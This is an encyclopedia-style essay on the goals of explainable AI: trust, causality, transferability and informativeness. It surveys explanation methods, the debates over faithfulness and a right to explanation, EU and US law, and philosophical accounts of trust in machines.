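# Trust, causality, transferability and informativeness as goals of explainable AI, and whether explanations deliver them

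## Explainable AI and the origin of its four goals

Explainable artificial intelligence (XAI) is the study of how to make the outputs of machine-learning models understandable to people, especially when they affect health, liberty or money. Researchers usually list four goals for it: helping people trust a model, learn about causes from it, know whether it will work elsewhere, and get information they can use. The list goes back to Lipton (2016), who complained in *The Mythos of Model Interpretability* that researchers kept calling their models interpretable without defining the word or saying why the property was useful.

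People wanted explanations from AI systems before the term "explainable AI" existed. *Defining Explainable AI for Requirements Analysis* (2026) traces this wish to the expert systems of early AI research, which reasoned with hand-written rules. Such a program could justify its advice by citing a rule. In *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box*, Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell (2017) give the example of a system that recommends a tax cut. When a user asks why, it cites the preconditions for one (high inflation and trade deficits) and says that both hold. Most models that learn from data have no such rule to cite. In the *Introduction* to a textbook on interpretable machine learning, Christoph Molnar dates the field's sudden growth to around 2015.

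### Models, black boxes and transparent models

Most of the models at issue come from supervised learning, in which an algorithm takes a large set of past cases with known answers and adjusts a formula until it reproduces those answers well. The resulting trained model can then produce outputs for new cases. For example, a bank might train a model on its old loans, with each borrower's income, debts and late payments as the inputs and whether the borrower repaid as the known answer. The model then outputs a probability of repayment for each new applicant, and the bank refuses anyone below a cut-off.

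Training of this kind finds correlations and can use any that improve prediction. In the later magazine version of *The Mythos of Model Interpretability*, Lipton imagines a set of pictures in which the only orange objects are basketballs. A model trained on them might label every orange object a basketball, and it would still score well on further pictures from the same source.

A black-box model turns inputs into outputs in a way people cannot follow. Rudin (2018) writes in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* that this happens either because the model is too complicated for anyone to understand or because its owner keeps it secret. Neural networks are too complicated, since one prediction can take millions of multiplications (Molnar, *Methods Overview*). COMPAS, a commercial score that US courts use in bail and parole decisions to estimate whether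 a person will be arrested again, is secret. It draws on more than 130 factors, but Rudin judges from its documentation that people could follow the model if the company published it.

A transparent model is simple enough for a person to follow directly. Rudin gives an example that does the same job as COMPAS: predict an arrest within two years for men aged 18 to 20, for people aged 21 to 23 with two or three prior offences, and for anyone with more than three prior offences; otherwise predict no arrest. A machine-learning algorithm produces this rule list by searching for the one that minimises the share of past cases it gets wrong plus a penalty, λ, for each rule. When λ is 0.01, an extra rule must cut the error rate by at least one percentage point to be included. Rudin reports that, on data from Broward County, Florida, the list and COMPAS have similar rates of both correct and mistaken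 predictions.

A simple form does not guarantee transparency, though. Lipton distinguishes three meanings of transparency: a person can work through the whole calculation in reasonable time, each input and weight has an intuitive meaning, or mathematicians can prove how the training procedure behaves. A linear model, which adds up weighted inputs, always meets the third definition, but nobody can work through one with thousands of inputs. Its weights can also be misleading. The weight linking vaccination to flu risk may be positive or negative depending on whether the model also has inputs for old age, infancy and weak immunity.

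### Kinds of explanation

A bank that wants to keep its black-box model can use a post hoc explanation, an account of the output that a separate procedure or the model itself produces after training. This does not change the model, so its accuracy stays the same. The kind of explanation determines what a refused applicant receives.

A feature attribution gives every input a score for its part in the output, such as −0.20 for existing debt, −0.12 for late payments and +0.04 for years in the same job. If the model had read a scanned bank statement as an image, each pixel would have a score, and the bank could show the scores as a heat map, called a saliency map, with the overdraft line highlighted. A counterfactual explanation states a small change that would have altered the result. In Wachter and colleagues' example, the applicant earned £30,000 and would have got the loan with an income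 of £45,000. An example-based explanation shows the applicant past borrowers whom the model treats as similar, most of whom defaulted. A written rationale gives reasons in ordinary language, for instance that repayments would take too large a share of the applicant's income. Written rationales also include the step-by-step reasoning that a language model writes before it answers.

The best-known methods for feature attribution are LIME and SHAP. SHAP divides the output among the inputs using a rule from game theory. *Why Should I Trust You?* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2016) introduced LIME, which makes many altered copies of the applicant's file, runs the black box on each, and fits a small linear model to the results, giving most weight to the copies closest to the original. If f is the black box and g the linear model, LIME looks for the g that minimises L(f, g, π) + Ω(g), where L measures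 how badly g imitates f, π is the weighting by closeness, and Ω is the complexity of g. The weights of g are the explanation. They describe the black box near this one applicant and may be quite wrong about another.

### Faithfulness

An explanation can be readable and still misrepresent the model. Faithfulness is the degree to which an explanation accurately describes what produced the model's output. In *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) contrast it with plausibility, which is how convincing people find the explanation. They warn that a plausible but unfaithful explanation may be the worst case, for example when it is presented to a judge. They also argue that people cannot rate faithfulness by inspecting an explanation, since anyone who knew how the model worked would not need one.

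A post hoc explanation is simpler than its model, so it is faithful only to a degree. Rudin argues that a perfectly faithful explanation would equal the model, making the original model unnecessary. An explanation can also match a model's outputs but misstate its reasons. Suppose a black box predicts arrests from age and criminal history, both of which correlate with race in the data. An imitation that uses race could agree with the black box on nearly every case but give a defendant a false reason for the prediction. According to *The Future of Human-Centric Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI) is not Post-Hoc Explanations*, recent work has found that post hoc methods systematically disagree about the same case and the same model, so the reasons a bank gives an applicant may depend on which method it uses.

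*Opening the Black Box* (2026), a survey of how language models reason, concludes that a model's written reasoning often does not reflect how it reached its answer. Such rationales can mislead because they read so much like an honest account. Du, Hoyle and colleagues (2026), in *Legibility is Not Interpretability*, measured how much each step of a model's reasoning affected its final answer, mostly with small models and mathematics problems. They restarted the model many times from each point in its reasoning and recorded how often it arrived at the same final answer. In one solution, two steps both read like routine self-checking, but one changed nothing and the other raised the chance of that answer from about 52% to 94%. Other language models, asked to pick out the important steps from the text, beat a simple baseline but fell well short of the best achievable score. The text of a rationale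 therefore carries some information about which steps mattered, but a reader cannot rely on it.

### Lipton's argument

Scoring a supervised model requires only its predictions and the known answers. A bank, for example, can set aside some old loans, run the model on them and count how often it was right. Nobody has to understand the model to do this, and the same method works for a rule list and a neural network. Managers, customers and regulators still ask for explanations, which they would have no reason to do if the score covered everything they cared about. Lipton infers that they have some aim the score does not capture, and that researchers should identify it before offering a remedy.

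A request for an explanation does not prove that people have aims the model's performance measure fails to capture. As Lipton allows, somebody may ask out of curiosity, or feel more at ease with a model they understand. But there are good reasons to expect uncaptured aims. Some aims are hard to write as a formula. A hiring algorithm, for example, should serve productivity, ethics and the law, but only productivity offers an obvious number to maximise. In other cases, the conditions of use differ from those of the test. In *Towards A Rigorous Science of Interpretable Machine Learning*, Doshi-Velez and Kim (2017) reach nearly the same view by considering when explanations are unnecessary. Sorting mail by postal code needs no explanation, in their account, because mistakes matter little or because long use has already validated the system. They argue that explanations are needed when the problem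 has not been fully specified.

Explanation is therefore sometimes a stopgap until researchers can measure an aim and test for it directly. Lipton suggests better scores as one way forward.

Lipton found these aims in the literature:

- Trust is confidence that the model will do well by a person's real objectives, or willingness to hand it control.
- Causality is the hope of learning from the model's associations what might cause what in the world.
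- Transferability is the model's capacity to keep working in conditions unlike those of its training.
- Informativeness is the supply of useful information, beyond the bare output, to a person who has to decide.

He added a fifth goal, fair and ethical decision-making, which means checking that automated decisions meet ethical standards, such as not discriminating by race. Fairness is also the clearest example of a goal that no longer depends entirely on explanations. Doshi-Velez and Kim note that researchers had already defined it formally and could study it rigorously without them.

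### From five goals to nine

In *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)*, a survey of roughly 400 contributions, Barredo Arrieta, Díaz-Rodríguez and colleagues (2019) extended the list to nine goals and matched each goal with the papers aimed at it. One paper could appear under several goals.

| Goal | What people want from an explainable model | Papers |
|---|---|---|
| Informativeness | Information about the problem and the model's inner relations | 111 |
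| Transferability | Knowledge of the model's limits, so that they can reuse it | 50 |
| Accessibility | A way for non-experts to take part in improving the model | 31 |
| Confidence | Assurance that the model is robust and stable | 15 |
| Fairness | A view of bias in the data or the results | 14 |
| Trustworthiness | Confidence that the model will act as intended | 9 |
| Interactivity | The ability to adjust the model and interact with it | 8 |
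| Causality | Hints of cause and effect among the variables | 7 |
| Privacy awareness | A check on what private data the model has captured | 1 |

The low figure for trustworthiness is odd, since the survey also notes that several authors call it the primary aim of the field. Later reviews do the same, including *A Comprehensive Perspective on Explainable AI across the Machine Learning Workflow* (2025). Perhaps people cite trust to justify the field, while those who build a particular method claim something more modest. The high figure for informativeness should be discounted somewhat, because almost any method that extracts something from a model can be described as informative. The counts also cover only the goals stated in the papers, and are not evidence that the explanations achieved them.

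One problem is that each goal can describe the model, the explanation or the person. For transferability, the bank's model may work in another country. Separately, an explanation may show that the model relies on a postcode that means nothing there. A loan officer who reads the explanation may or may not then predict correctly where the model will fail. Similarly, a model can deserve trust, an explanation can give grounds for it and a person can feel it.

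An explanation can pass a test on one of these three and fail a test on another, as an invented case from Jacovi and Goldberg shows. A system highlights words in a text as the supposed reasons for its output, but it picks random meaningful words when the output is right and random punctuation marks when it is wrong. Users soon learn to distrust the punctuation and make better decisions, so the explanation has informed them, yet it reports nothing about how the model works. It would pass an experiment on users but fail a test of faithfulness. Tests of the explanation alone can also mislead. *Unifying VXAI* (2025), a review of evaluation methods, observes that a saliency map which highlights the entire image is certainly complete but unlikely to be correct. Each goal therefore needs its own definition and a test on whichever of the three it concerns.

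Tests on people are the rarest kind of evaluation in explainable AI. In *Fewer Than 1% of Explainable AI Papers Validate Explainability with Humans*, Suh, Hurley and colleagues (2025) found 18,254 papers on explainable AI in a large database and could confirm a human evaluation in 128 of them, or 0.7%. The true share is surely higher, because their search terms included phrases like "user evaluation" but not "user study". They point out that even if they had undercounted tenfold, the share would be only 7%.

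## Competing accounts of what explanations are for

Before researchers can test an explanation on people, they have to decide what would count as success. When a bank uses a model to assess loans, success might mean that loan officers make better decisions or that applicants can appeal. Some would say the bank should spend its money on checking the model rather than explaining it. The literature contains five main positions, and much of the disagreement is about which of these aims matters most.

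### Explanations as tools

Doshi-Velez and Kim judge an explanation by how much it helps with a task. Their premises are that designers often cannot specify everything they want from a system, and that an explanation can reveal the effects of those omissions. An explanation is therefore worth having where the specification is incomplete.

Unlike ordinary uncertainty, this kind of gap can't be quantified. Engineers can calculate how far off their estimate of a missile's position may be, but not the size of a gap left by a requirement that nobody thought of. In one of Doshi-Velez and Kim's examples, a clinical system aims to control cholesterol without considering whether patients will stick to the treatment. A doctor who sees the reasons for a recommendation might notice this omission, even though the system scores well on cholesterol.

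On this view, researchers can measure an explanation's value. The most demanding test checks whether explanations help real users find errors while doing their real job, such as diagnosing patients. Doshi-Velez and Kim add that researchers should see how much human-written explanations help with the same job. Cheaper tests give laypeople a simplified task, such as predicting the model's output from the explanation. The cheapest tests involve no people and score a property like the number of rules, which makes sense only if earlier experiments have shown that the property helps people.

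If explanations matter most where nobody can state the goal in full, it is unclear how anyone can score them against a stated goal. One reply is that people can often recognise a fault they could not have listed in advance. Researchers could build a loan model that unfairly penalises one postcode, without telling the loan officers who use it, and count how many find the fault with and without explanations. This test would cover only the kinds of fault that researchers think to plant. Where the goal is clear, decision theory can quantify what an explanation adds.

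### Different explanations for different people

In *What Do We Want From Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)?*, Langer, Oster and colleagues (2021) distinguish five groups with a stake in an AI system: users, developers, the people it affects, the organisations that deploy it and regulators. They argue that an explanation succeeds if it satisfies what a group wants, which it does by improving the group's understanding. Since the groups want different things, no single standard can separate good explanations from bad ones.

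Their account helps to locate failures. A refused applicant may receive the wrong information, or correct information that she cannot follow. She may also fully understand the refusal but have no way to act on it. A better explanation would help in the first two cases but not in the last.

Langer and colleagues also recorded which claims about explanations were supported by evidence. For trust, their table lists 67 sources with untested claims that explanations could help, and only 11 that tested this. Of those 11, two found an effect, three had mixed results and six were inconclusive.

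Zhou and Danks (2020), in *Different “Intelligibility” for Different Folks*, reach a similar conclusion by asking what each person can do with the information. They use the example of a face recognition system:

- People whom the system identifies can change only what goes into it, so they need to know which differences in their appearance or the lighting would have changed the result. Somebody who knows that an output equals x² − y² can work this out without knowing which of infinitely many procedures computes it.
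- People who run the system need to know what a match means and in which conditions the system works. The developers' design documents may already contain the answer.
- Engineers need to know the internal process, because they are the ones who will alter it. Deep neural networks (those with many layers) can almost never meet this need, but the other two groups do not require it.

This standard may be too easy to meet, because a false explanation could still serve people's goals. Zhou and Danks accept that it could, since a simplified description may help a user even if it is wrong about situations she will never encounter. But they make truth the default. They also ask what people have reason to understand, which may differ from what makes them feel informed, so a bank could not meet the standard just by leaving applicants content.

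In *Explanatory Pluralism in Explainable AI*, Yao (2021) proposes a further safeguard, which is to judge each kind of explanation by the change it lets somebody make. By this standard, an engineer's explanation fails if it does not help her repair the model, even if customers like it. None of this settles what to do when the groups' interests conflict. For example, a bank may want its customers to accept a decision that they have good reason to contest.

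### Explanations as a right

Some philosophers put the person on the receiving end first. Vredenburgh (2022), in *The Right to Explanation*, describes teachers in Washington, D.C., who lost their jobs partly because of a secret scoring model. One of their colleagues, Sarah Bax, asked how the city could justify a measure that it was unable to explain. Vredenburgh's argument for a right to explanation runs as follows:

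1. People have a strong interest in "informed self-advocacy", which means having a say in the rules, planning around them and challenging mistakes.
2. Opaque decisions threaten this interest in powerful institutions that people cannot realistically avoid, such as courts, employers and lenders.
3. Explanations protect it better than other kinds of information do.
4. Institutions can provide them at a tolerable cost.
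5. Therefore these institutions owe explanations to the people they make decisions about.

Vredenburgh wants an explanation to state the rule, the main reasons for it and what people generally have to do to satisfy it. Wachter and colleagues ask only that counterfactual explanations help people understand a decision, contest it or get a different result next time, without revealing how the system works internally. An applicant who learns that an income of £45,000 would have been enough knows what to aim for, but not why the bank relies on income or whether it should. Vredenburgh's kind of explanation would give her grounds to challenge the rule itself.

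A serious difficulty is that a simple explanation may be too vague to use, a detailed one too hard to follow, and one tailored to each person too expensive. Vredenburgh replies that a high-level description of the rules is enough if people have free expert help to use it. In Australia, for example, an algorithm looked for welfare overpayments by spreading each person's yearly income evenly across the year, so people with seasonal work received false debt notices. Anyone who knew this rule could see the mistake without reading any code.

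That example works because the rule was simple. For a neural network, Vredenburgh suggests building a simpler model that imitates it, but explanations drawn from the simpler model can be false. Vredenburgh accepts that false explanations are useless or harmful, so the right depends on explanations being faithful enough to act on.

Karlan and Kugelberg (2025), in *No right to an explanation*, argue that explanations are usually superfluous, impossible to obtain or inferior to other ways of protecting people. Cordasco and Véliz argue that in open-ended decisions, where the decision-maker has to discover the criteria along the way, demanding reasons that others can check makes the decisions worse. They conclude that self-advocacy alone cannot support a general right to explanation, although legality, fairness or trust may still require explanations in particular cases.

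Vredenburgh's best reply to those who prefer other safeguards is the case of Kyle Behm, a job applicant with bipolar disorder. Several employers turned him down after personality tests. He learned from a friend that he had scored "red", and his father, a retired lawyer, suspected discrimination and filed a complaint. Most applicants have no lawyer in the family and would not know what a bad score implied. Karlan and Kugelberg allow that sometimes only an explanation would expose an unjustified decision, but they consider such cases too rare to support a right. Their rarity is partly an empirical question, and it is hard to measure because people who never learn the reasons for a decision seldom discover that it was mistaken.

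### Accuracy before explanation

Other writers think that demanding explanations can do harm. Buijsman (2026) sets out their position in *Accuracy is not all you need!* before criticising it. These writers argue that high-stakes decisions should produce good outcomes, that tests can show a model to be reliable without explaining it, and that insisting on an explanation may mean using a less accurate model. They conclude that hospitals and courts should put reliability first.

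Buijsman traces the medical version to the philosopher Alex London, who points out that doctors often lack a theory of why their treatments work. They prescribed aspirin for pain for nearly a century without knowing its mechanism, and are still uncertain how lithium stabilises mood. Ghassemi, Oakden-Rayner and Beam (2021), in *The false hope of current approaches to explainable artificial intelligence*, add that current explanation methods can mislead doctors about individual patients. They recommend thorough validation, including tests on data from sources other than the developers' own.

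Maya Krishnan, another philosopher whom Buijsman discusses, responds to three reasons for demanding explanations. The first is that decision-makers need to justify relying on a model, and she answers that a good record is enough justification. The second is the risk of discrimination, which auditors can detect by comparing outcomes across groups. The third is that people have to combine the model's output with their own judgement, and she suggests that knowing which features the model considered is enough for this.

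Buijsman objects that an accurate model does not guarantee accurate decisions, because a person usually makes the final decision. He cites an experiment in which 181 professional recruiters assessed 44 job candidates. Those with an 85% accurate AI system did worse than those with a 75% accurate one, apparently because they put in less effort. He also doubts Krishnan's third answer, since showing people feature scores has done little to improve their decisions.

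This last finding weakens the case for current explanations too. A defender of accuracy can reply that the hospital should test the doctor and the model together. The comparison with drugs supports this, because a drug trial measures what happens to patients who take the drug. The equivalent for a model is a trial of what happens to patients when doctors use it, and a high score on old medical records does not replace that trial. Buijsman concedes that if an opaque system still produces better results in practice, one cannot argue against it on the basis of outcomes.

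### Transparent models instead of explained black boxes

Rudin agrees that post hoc explanations are unreliable, arguing that they cannot be completely faithful to the model. But she concludes that institutions should use transparent models, rather than black boxes with explanations attached, for decisions in areas such as bail and medicine, where mistakes can ruin lives. She argues that transparent models are often just as accurate.

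Many people assume that transparency costs accuracy, and Zhou and Danks give the simple argument for this. If I is the set of transparent models and M is the set of all models, then I is part of M, so

best accuracy in I ≤ best accuracy in M.

The formula allows the two to be equal, however, so it does not show that they differ. Rudin expects little or no difference for many problems with well-structured data, because such data often allow many models of nearly equal accuracy, some of which are likely to be simple. Buijsman cites several studies that found no clear trade-off. The argument is weaker for images and free text, where individual pixels or words mean little.

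In *Explaining machine learning decisions*, Zerilli disputes the premise that an explanation must be faithful to a model's internal workings. People justify their decisions by citing beliefs and aims, and we don't usually expect them to describe their neurons. We similarly predict a chess computer's moves by assuming that it wants to win and knows the rules. Zerilli argues that an explanation in terms of beliefs and aims is often enough to judge whether a decision was justified, as long as it matches how the system behaves.

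The proviso matters because an imitation can match a black box's outputs and still misrepresent how it produced them. Such an explanation is worse than none for a defendant who wants to know whether the court discriminated against him. Zerilli's standard is safer for someone who only needs to predict what a system will do. Only experiments can show whether people make better decisions with a transparent model.

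### What the law requires

The law has adopted parts of several positions. Article 22 of the European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) restricts decisions that a machine makes alone and that have legal or similarly serious effects. It allows them only where they are necessary for a contract, a law authorises them or the person explicitly consents. In the contract and consent cases, the person can demand human involvement and contest the decision. Article 15 entitles people to meaningful information about the logic of such decisions.

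The EU Court of Justice explained what this means in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* in February 2025. A mobile phone company had refused a customer a €10-a-month contract after an automated credit check. The court held that she could demand an intelligible account of the procedure and principles actually used to produce her result, and that a complex formula would not be enough. It suggested that it might be enough to tell her how far different personal data would have changed the result, which comes close to a counterfactual explanation. If a company claims that the information is a trade secret, a court or data protection authority must weigh the competing interests.

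Article 86 of the EU's AI Act adds a right that also covers decisions in which a human takes part. It applies to listed high-risk uses, such as hiring and credit scoring, where the decision has legal or similarly significant effects that the affected person considers harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights. The organisation must explain the AI system's role and the main elements of the decision. The European consumer federation BEUC calls this right essential for redress in *Consumers’ right to explanation under AI decision making* (2026). Under the Act as adopted in 2024, Article 86 applies from 2 August 2026, but in November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing the requirements for high-risk systems, the category on which the article depends.

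In the United States, the Equal Credit Opportunity Act and its Regulation B require lenders to give refused applicants the specific principal reasons or tell them they can ask for them. Saying that the applicant's score was too low is not enough. But a lender may give "length of residence" as a reason without saying how or why it counted against the applicant, who may still not know what to change. The law requires something like the top few entries in a feature attribution.

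### Two proposals from 2026

*Bridging the Disciplinary Gap in Explainable AI* (2026) responds to these disagreements by putting the goals in order. It argues that higher-level goals such as trust and accountability rest on more basic properties such as faithfulness and robustness (stability when conditions change). The paper draws the goals as a graph, with an arrow from one goal to another if the first must be in place before anyone can sensibly pursue the second. Researchers then look for the weakest link and turn it into a technical problem they can test.

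The arrows in the paper's graphs depend on the purpose of the explanation. In its example of a legal audit, inspectors need accessible and understandable explanations before they can verify that a system is safe or fair. In its example of a person supervising a system, the robustness of the AI depends on the robustness of the explanation method. That claim is doubtful, since even without explaining a model, engineers can measure how well it performs when its inputs change, and the paper notes that most such properties have their own measures. The paper describes its graphs as the product of judgement and says that nobody has yet tested them on a large scale.

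The ordering is more convincing as advice about when trust is justified than as a description of how people behave. People can trust a persuasive explanation even when it is completely unfaithful. They can also have good reason to trust a model that has an excellent record but no explanation.

In *Beyond Explainable AI (XAI)*, Afroogh, Ahmed and colleagues (2026) want the field to stop relying on post hoc explanations to win users' trust. They share Rudin's view that a perfectly faithful explanation would equal the model, and conclude that any explanation of a black box is either unfaithful or of unknown faithfulness. They also cite a review of 34 explanation systems, which found that letting users interact with a system and adapt it improved their understanding the most but was the least used approach.

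They propose four replacements:

- experts who test and certify a system's predictions against established knowledge and real outcomes
- firmer scientific foundations for AI
- systems designed for particular groups of users
- technical study of models' inner workings that makes no claim to explain the world

The first of these prioritizes accuracy, while the third also holds that different people have different needs. Afroogh and colleagues accept that explanation tools help with debugging, so their criticism is narrower than their title suggests. Their dilemma also leaves out explanations that are partly faithful and whose faithfulness researchers have measured. These may be good enough for some tasks but not for others, such as telling a defendant why a court refused him bail.

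### An accurate sepsis alarm that nobody can explain

Sepsis is a life-threatening condition in which the body's response to an infection damages its own organs. Early treatment saves lives, but the first signs are easy to miss. Suppose a hospital tests an alarm on the records of 1,000 patients, 50 of whom developed sepsis. The alarm sounds for 80 patients, including 40 of the 50 with sepsis. The doctors on duty had spotted only 25 by the same point. Nobody can say why the alarm sounds for one patient and not another.

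For those who put accuracy first, the 15 extra patients are a strong reason to use the alarm. They should still want a trial on the wards. The alarm might have learned to sound when a doctor orders a blood test for infection, in which case it would score well on old records but alert doctors only to what they already suspected. Staff might also start to ignore it, since half its warnings are false.

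Doshi-Velez and Kim's approach would add a second comparison to the trial, between the alarm alone and the alarm with an explanation. The explanation is worth including if it helps doctors tell the 40 true warnings from the 40 false ones, or if it exposes a fault like the one with the blood test. If it does neither, the hospital loses little by leaving it out.

Rudin would first ask for a transparent model to compare with the black box. Vital signs and laboratory results are the kind of structured data on which simple models often do well. If a scorecard also raises an alarm for 80 patients and catches 39 of the 50, the black box is hard to justify. If it catches only 28, insisting on transparency means missing 12 more patients in every thousand, and Rudin's premise that the simple model is about as accurate no longer holds.

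The remaining two positions concern people whom the trial would overlook. A nurse needs to know how far ahead the alarm predicts and on which patients the hospital tested it, and she can be told both without an explanation of the model's inner workings. A patient with a fever cannot plan around the alarm's rules, so that part of Vredenburgh's argument barely applies here. The family of one of the ten patients the alarm missed has a stronger claim to an explanation. They may want to know why treatment came late, and it is not enough to tell them that the alarm did not sound if the doctor had stopped checking for herself.

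The law may not help them much. Article 22 of the GDPR probably does not apply if a doctor makes the real decision. Article 86 of the AI Act covers emergency triage systems but not medical devices in general, so whether it applies would depend on how the hospital uses the alarm.

The hospital could avoid some of these problems by using the AI differently. Buijsman describes a sepsis tool that suggests possible diagnoses and the tests that would best reduce the doctor's uncertainty, but leaves the verdict to her. She then decides from test results that she understands and can explain to a family. He argues that this satisfies both those who care about outcomes and those who care about the patient's right to reasons. Part of the process is still a black box, though. If the tool fails to suggest a test that would have revealed the infection, the doctor can explain her decision but not why the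 tool omitted that test.

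## Trust, trustworthiness and reliance defined

Researchers distinguish trust, which is an attitude, from reliance, which is the behaviour of acting on a system's output. A nurse who hurries to the bedside whenever the sepsis alarm sounds is relying on it, whether she trusts it or is only obeying hospital rules. Trustworthiness is the system's actual capacity to do what people trust it to do. An explanation can raise trust and reliance without making the alarm any better at detecting sepsis.

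### From trust in colleagues to trust in automation

Much of the work on trust in machines starts from a definition in management research. *An Integrative Model of Organizational Trust* (Mayer, Davis and Schoorman, 1995) describes trust as a willingness to be vulnerable to another party's actions. The truster expects the other party to do a particular thing that matters to her, and accepts the risk even if she cannot monitor or control that party.

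This definition distinguishes trust from cooperation and predictability. An employee may cooperate with a colleague she distrusts because a powerful manager would punish him for harming her, or because she has no alternative. A boss who always punishes whoever brings bad news is predictable, but employees will not want to bring him any. Trust can also be limited to particular tasks. A manager may trust an analyst with the figures but not with an important customer.

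Mayer and colleagues named three qualities that make a person seem trustworthy: ability, benevolence and integrity. Lee and See, in *Trust in automation* (2004), adapted the idea to machines such as autopilots. They define trust as the attitude that a person or machine will help someone achieve their goals when the outcome is uncertain and they have something to lose. Their counterparts to the three qualities are performance (how well the automation works), purpose (what its designers built it for) and process (how it works and whether that suits the situation). Users learn about performance mainly from test results and about process mainly from explanations.

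In Lee and See's account, beliefs about a machine shape trust, trust shapes the intention to use the machine, and the intention leads to reliance unless something intervenes. For example, an operator may trust an automatic controller but have no time to switch it on. People also sometimes have to rely on a system they do not trust much, as Raees and Papangelis (2026) point out in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*.

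Trust can also be too high or too low for what a machine can do. Lee and See use "calibration" to mean how well the two match. The crew of the cruise ship *Royal Majesty* failed to step in when an automated navigation system malfunctioned, and the ship drifted off course for 24 hours before running aground. Operators in some paper mills made the opposite mistake and rejected automated controllers that could have helped them.

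People may have the right amount of trust on average and still trust the wrong machines. Suppose doctors rate their trust in two diagnostic tools at 74 and 76 out of 100, when the tools are right 55% and 95% of the time. Average trust and average accuracy are both 75, but the doctors trust the bad tool almost as much as the good one. Lee and See call this poor resolution. They also want trust to be specific, so that a user trusts each function of a machine only as far as that function is trustworthy at that moment.

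### Trust in a contract

Jacovi, Miller and colleagues (2020), in *Formalizing Trust in Artificial Intelligence*, offer the most precise account of trust in AI. They define the main terms for a person H, a model M and a contract C, which is some specific behaviour that H expects of M:

- M is trustworthy to C if it is capable of keeping C.
- H trusts M to keep C if H believes that M is trustworthy to C and accepts being vulnerable to what M does.
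- H distrusts M if H believes that M is not trustworthy to C and for that reason refuses to be vulnerable.
- H's trust is warranted if M's trustworthiness causes it, so that a change in M's capability could change H's trust. Distrust is warranted if M's incapability causes it.

Trust in this sense requires risk. A loan officer can trust a credit score only if a default seems both undesirable and possible. Trust also requires a contract, which specifies what the model is trusted to do. Predicting defaults accurately, treating ethnic groups alike and keeping data private are separate contracts. A model may meet one but not another, and whether it meets a given contract may depend on the setting. A question about whether people trust a model is therefore incomplete unless it specifies what they trust the model to do and in what setting.

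Jacovi and colleagues define warranted trust by its cause. In their example, a company builds an accurate model and gives it an attractive interface. Someone who trusts the model because of the interface would still trust it if its predictions got worse, so their trust is unwarranted even though the model is accurate. This suggests a test in which researchers measure people's trust, make the model better or worse, and measure their trust again. The size of the change in trust indicates how much of it was warranted.

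Warranted trust in a model can come from its reasoning or its track record, just as a patient might trust a doctor for citing respected studies or for a long history of correct diagnoses. Jacovi and colleagues call trust in the reasoning intrinsic. It requires a person to understand how the model actually reaches its outputs and to find that this matches her own idea of good reasoning. An unfaithful explanation cannot give her that understanding. Even a transparent model may not earn intrinsic trust, because a layperson may follow every step of a small decision tree for a specialist task without knowing whether the steps are sensible.

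Extrinsic trust, which is trust in a model's track record, can come from an expert's endorsement, results in actual use, or a test on cases with known answers. It is only as sound as the evaluation behind it. The test cases must resemble future cases, and the score must measure whether the model fulfils the contract in question. Fairness is difficult to score because it has several formal measures, and no model can satisfy them all at once.

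### Lipton's dilemma

Many papers claim that people need to understand a model before they can trust it. Lipton asks what "trust" means in this claim, and his question leads to a dilemma:

1. Trust is either confidence that the model will perform well or a feeling of ease with a model one understands.
2. If it is confidence in performance, a sufficiently accurate model can earn it by passing tests, and understanding the model adds nothing.
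3. If it is a feeling of ease, it may serve no useful purpose.
4. So neither kind of trust gives people a good reason to demand that they understand the model.

Lipton avoids this conclusion by rejecting the first premise. Trust might instead mean confidence that the model will serve people's real aims when it is in use. His example is a model that forecasts crime to help a police force decide where to send officers. People might trust its forecasts to be accurate but not trust it to account for racial bias in its data. If the force has over-policed some neighbourhoods, its records will show more crime there. The model will then forecast more crime in those neighbourhoods, and the extra officers sent there will record still more. The model could still score well when tested against the same records.

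Under this third meaning, explanations can serve as a stopgap where nobody can yet test the real aim directly. Such a test may exist for the crime forecasts, since an auditor could compare them with a survey of crime victims.

The third premise is also questionable, since comfort can be useful. The paper-mill operators might have benefited from feeling more at ease with their controllers. But an explanation that makes people comfortable with a good machine could make them just as comfortable with a bad one.

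Lipton adds that trust may mean being willing to hand over control, and then it matters which cases a model gets wrong as well as how many. Suppose a doctor and two models each misdiagnose 10 patients in 100. Model A is wrong about the same ten as the doctor, so replacing her with it adds no errors. Model B is wrong about ten patients whom she would have diagnosed correctly. The models are equally accurate, but only model B gives the hospital a reason to keep her checking its work. Model B is also more useful to her, because at least one of them is right about every patient, but she has to know when to believe it to benefit from this.

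Jacovi and colleagues apply this idea to an extreme case, a model that is right only half the time on yes-or-no questions. Suppose it is right about 90% of salaried applicants and 10% of self-employed ones, and the two groups are the same size. A loan officer who learns this from an explanation can follow the model for the salaried, do the opposite for the self-employed, and be right 90% of the time. Their conclusion that trusting a model's correctness means being able to tell its correct cases from its incorrect ones seems too strong. People can reasonably trust a model that is right 999 times in 1,000 without being able to spot the exception, and Jacovi and colleagues themselves count high general performance as a contract.

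### Whether people can trust machines at all

Some philosophers object that it is a mistake to speak of trusting machines. Baier, in *Trust and Antitrust* (1986), argues that trusting people means depending on their good will, whereas we can rely on people by depending only on their habits or fears. Kant's neighbours, for example, used his regular routine as a clock. If he had slept in one day, they might have been disappointed, but he would not have betrayed them. Baier also describes shoppers who no longer trust the local shop after somebody has poisoned goods on its shelves, but still rely on it for food because they have no choice.

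*In AI We Trust* (Ryan, 2020) applies this distinction to AI. Ryan grants that people can be confident in an AI system, believe it competent and be vulnerable to what it does. But he thinks trust also involves the possibility of betrayal, and a belief that the other party acts from good will or a sense of obligation. Current AI has no feelings that could move it to help someone who is counting on it, and nobody can hold it morally responsible. Ryan concludes that people can rely on AI but cannot trust it.

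Ryan argues that trust is more than a prediction based on past behaviour. He gives the example of a sexist employer who treats women well only because he fears legal penalties. The employer's female staff can predict his good behaviour and rely on it, but they do not trust him. Ryan also raises a practical concern that calling AI trustworthy draws attention away from the people who build and use it, and who should answer for the harm it does.

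Simion and Kelp (2023), in *Trustworthy artificial intelligence*, respond that this standard is too human-centred. People sensibly ask whether a self-driving car is trustworthy, and if they think it is, they do not change their minds when they learn that the car has no good will. On their view, something is trustworthy if it has a strong disposition to meet its obligations, and a machine's obligations come from its function. For example, a system for diagnosing cancer ought to recognise common tumours even if its designers forgot to include them. This usefully adds to the idea of a contract, because developers cannot then make a model trustworthy simply by promising very little.

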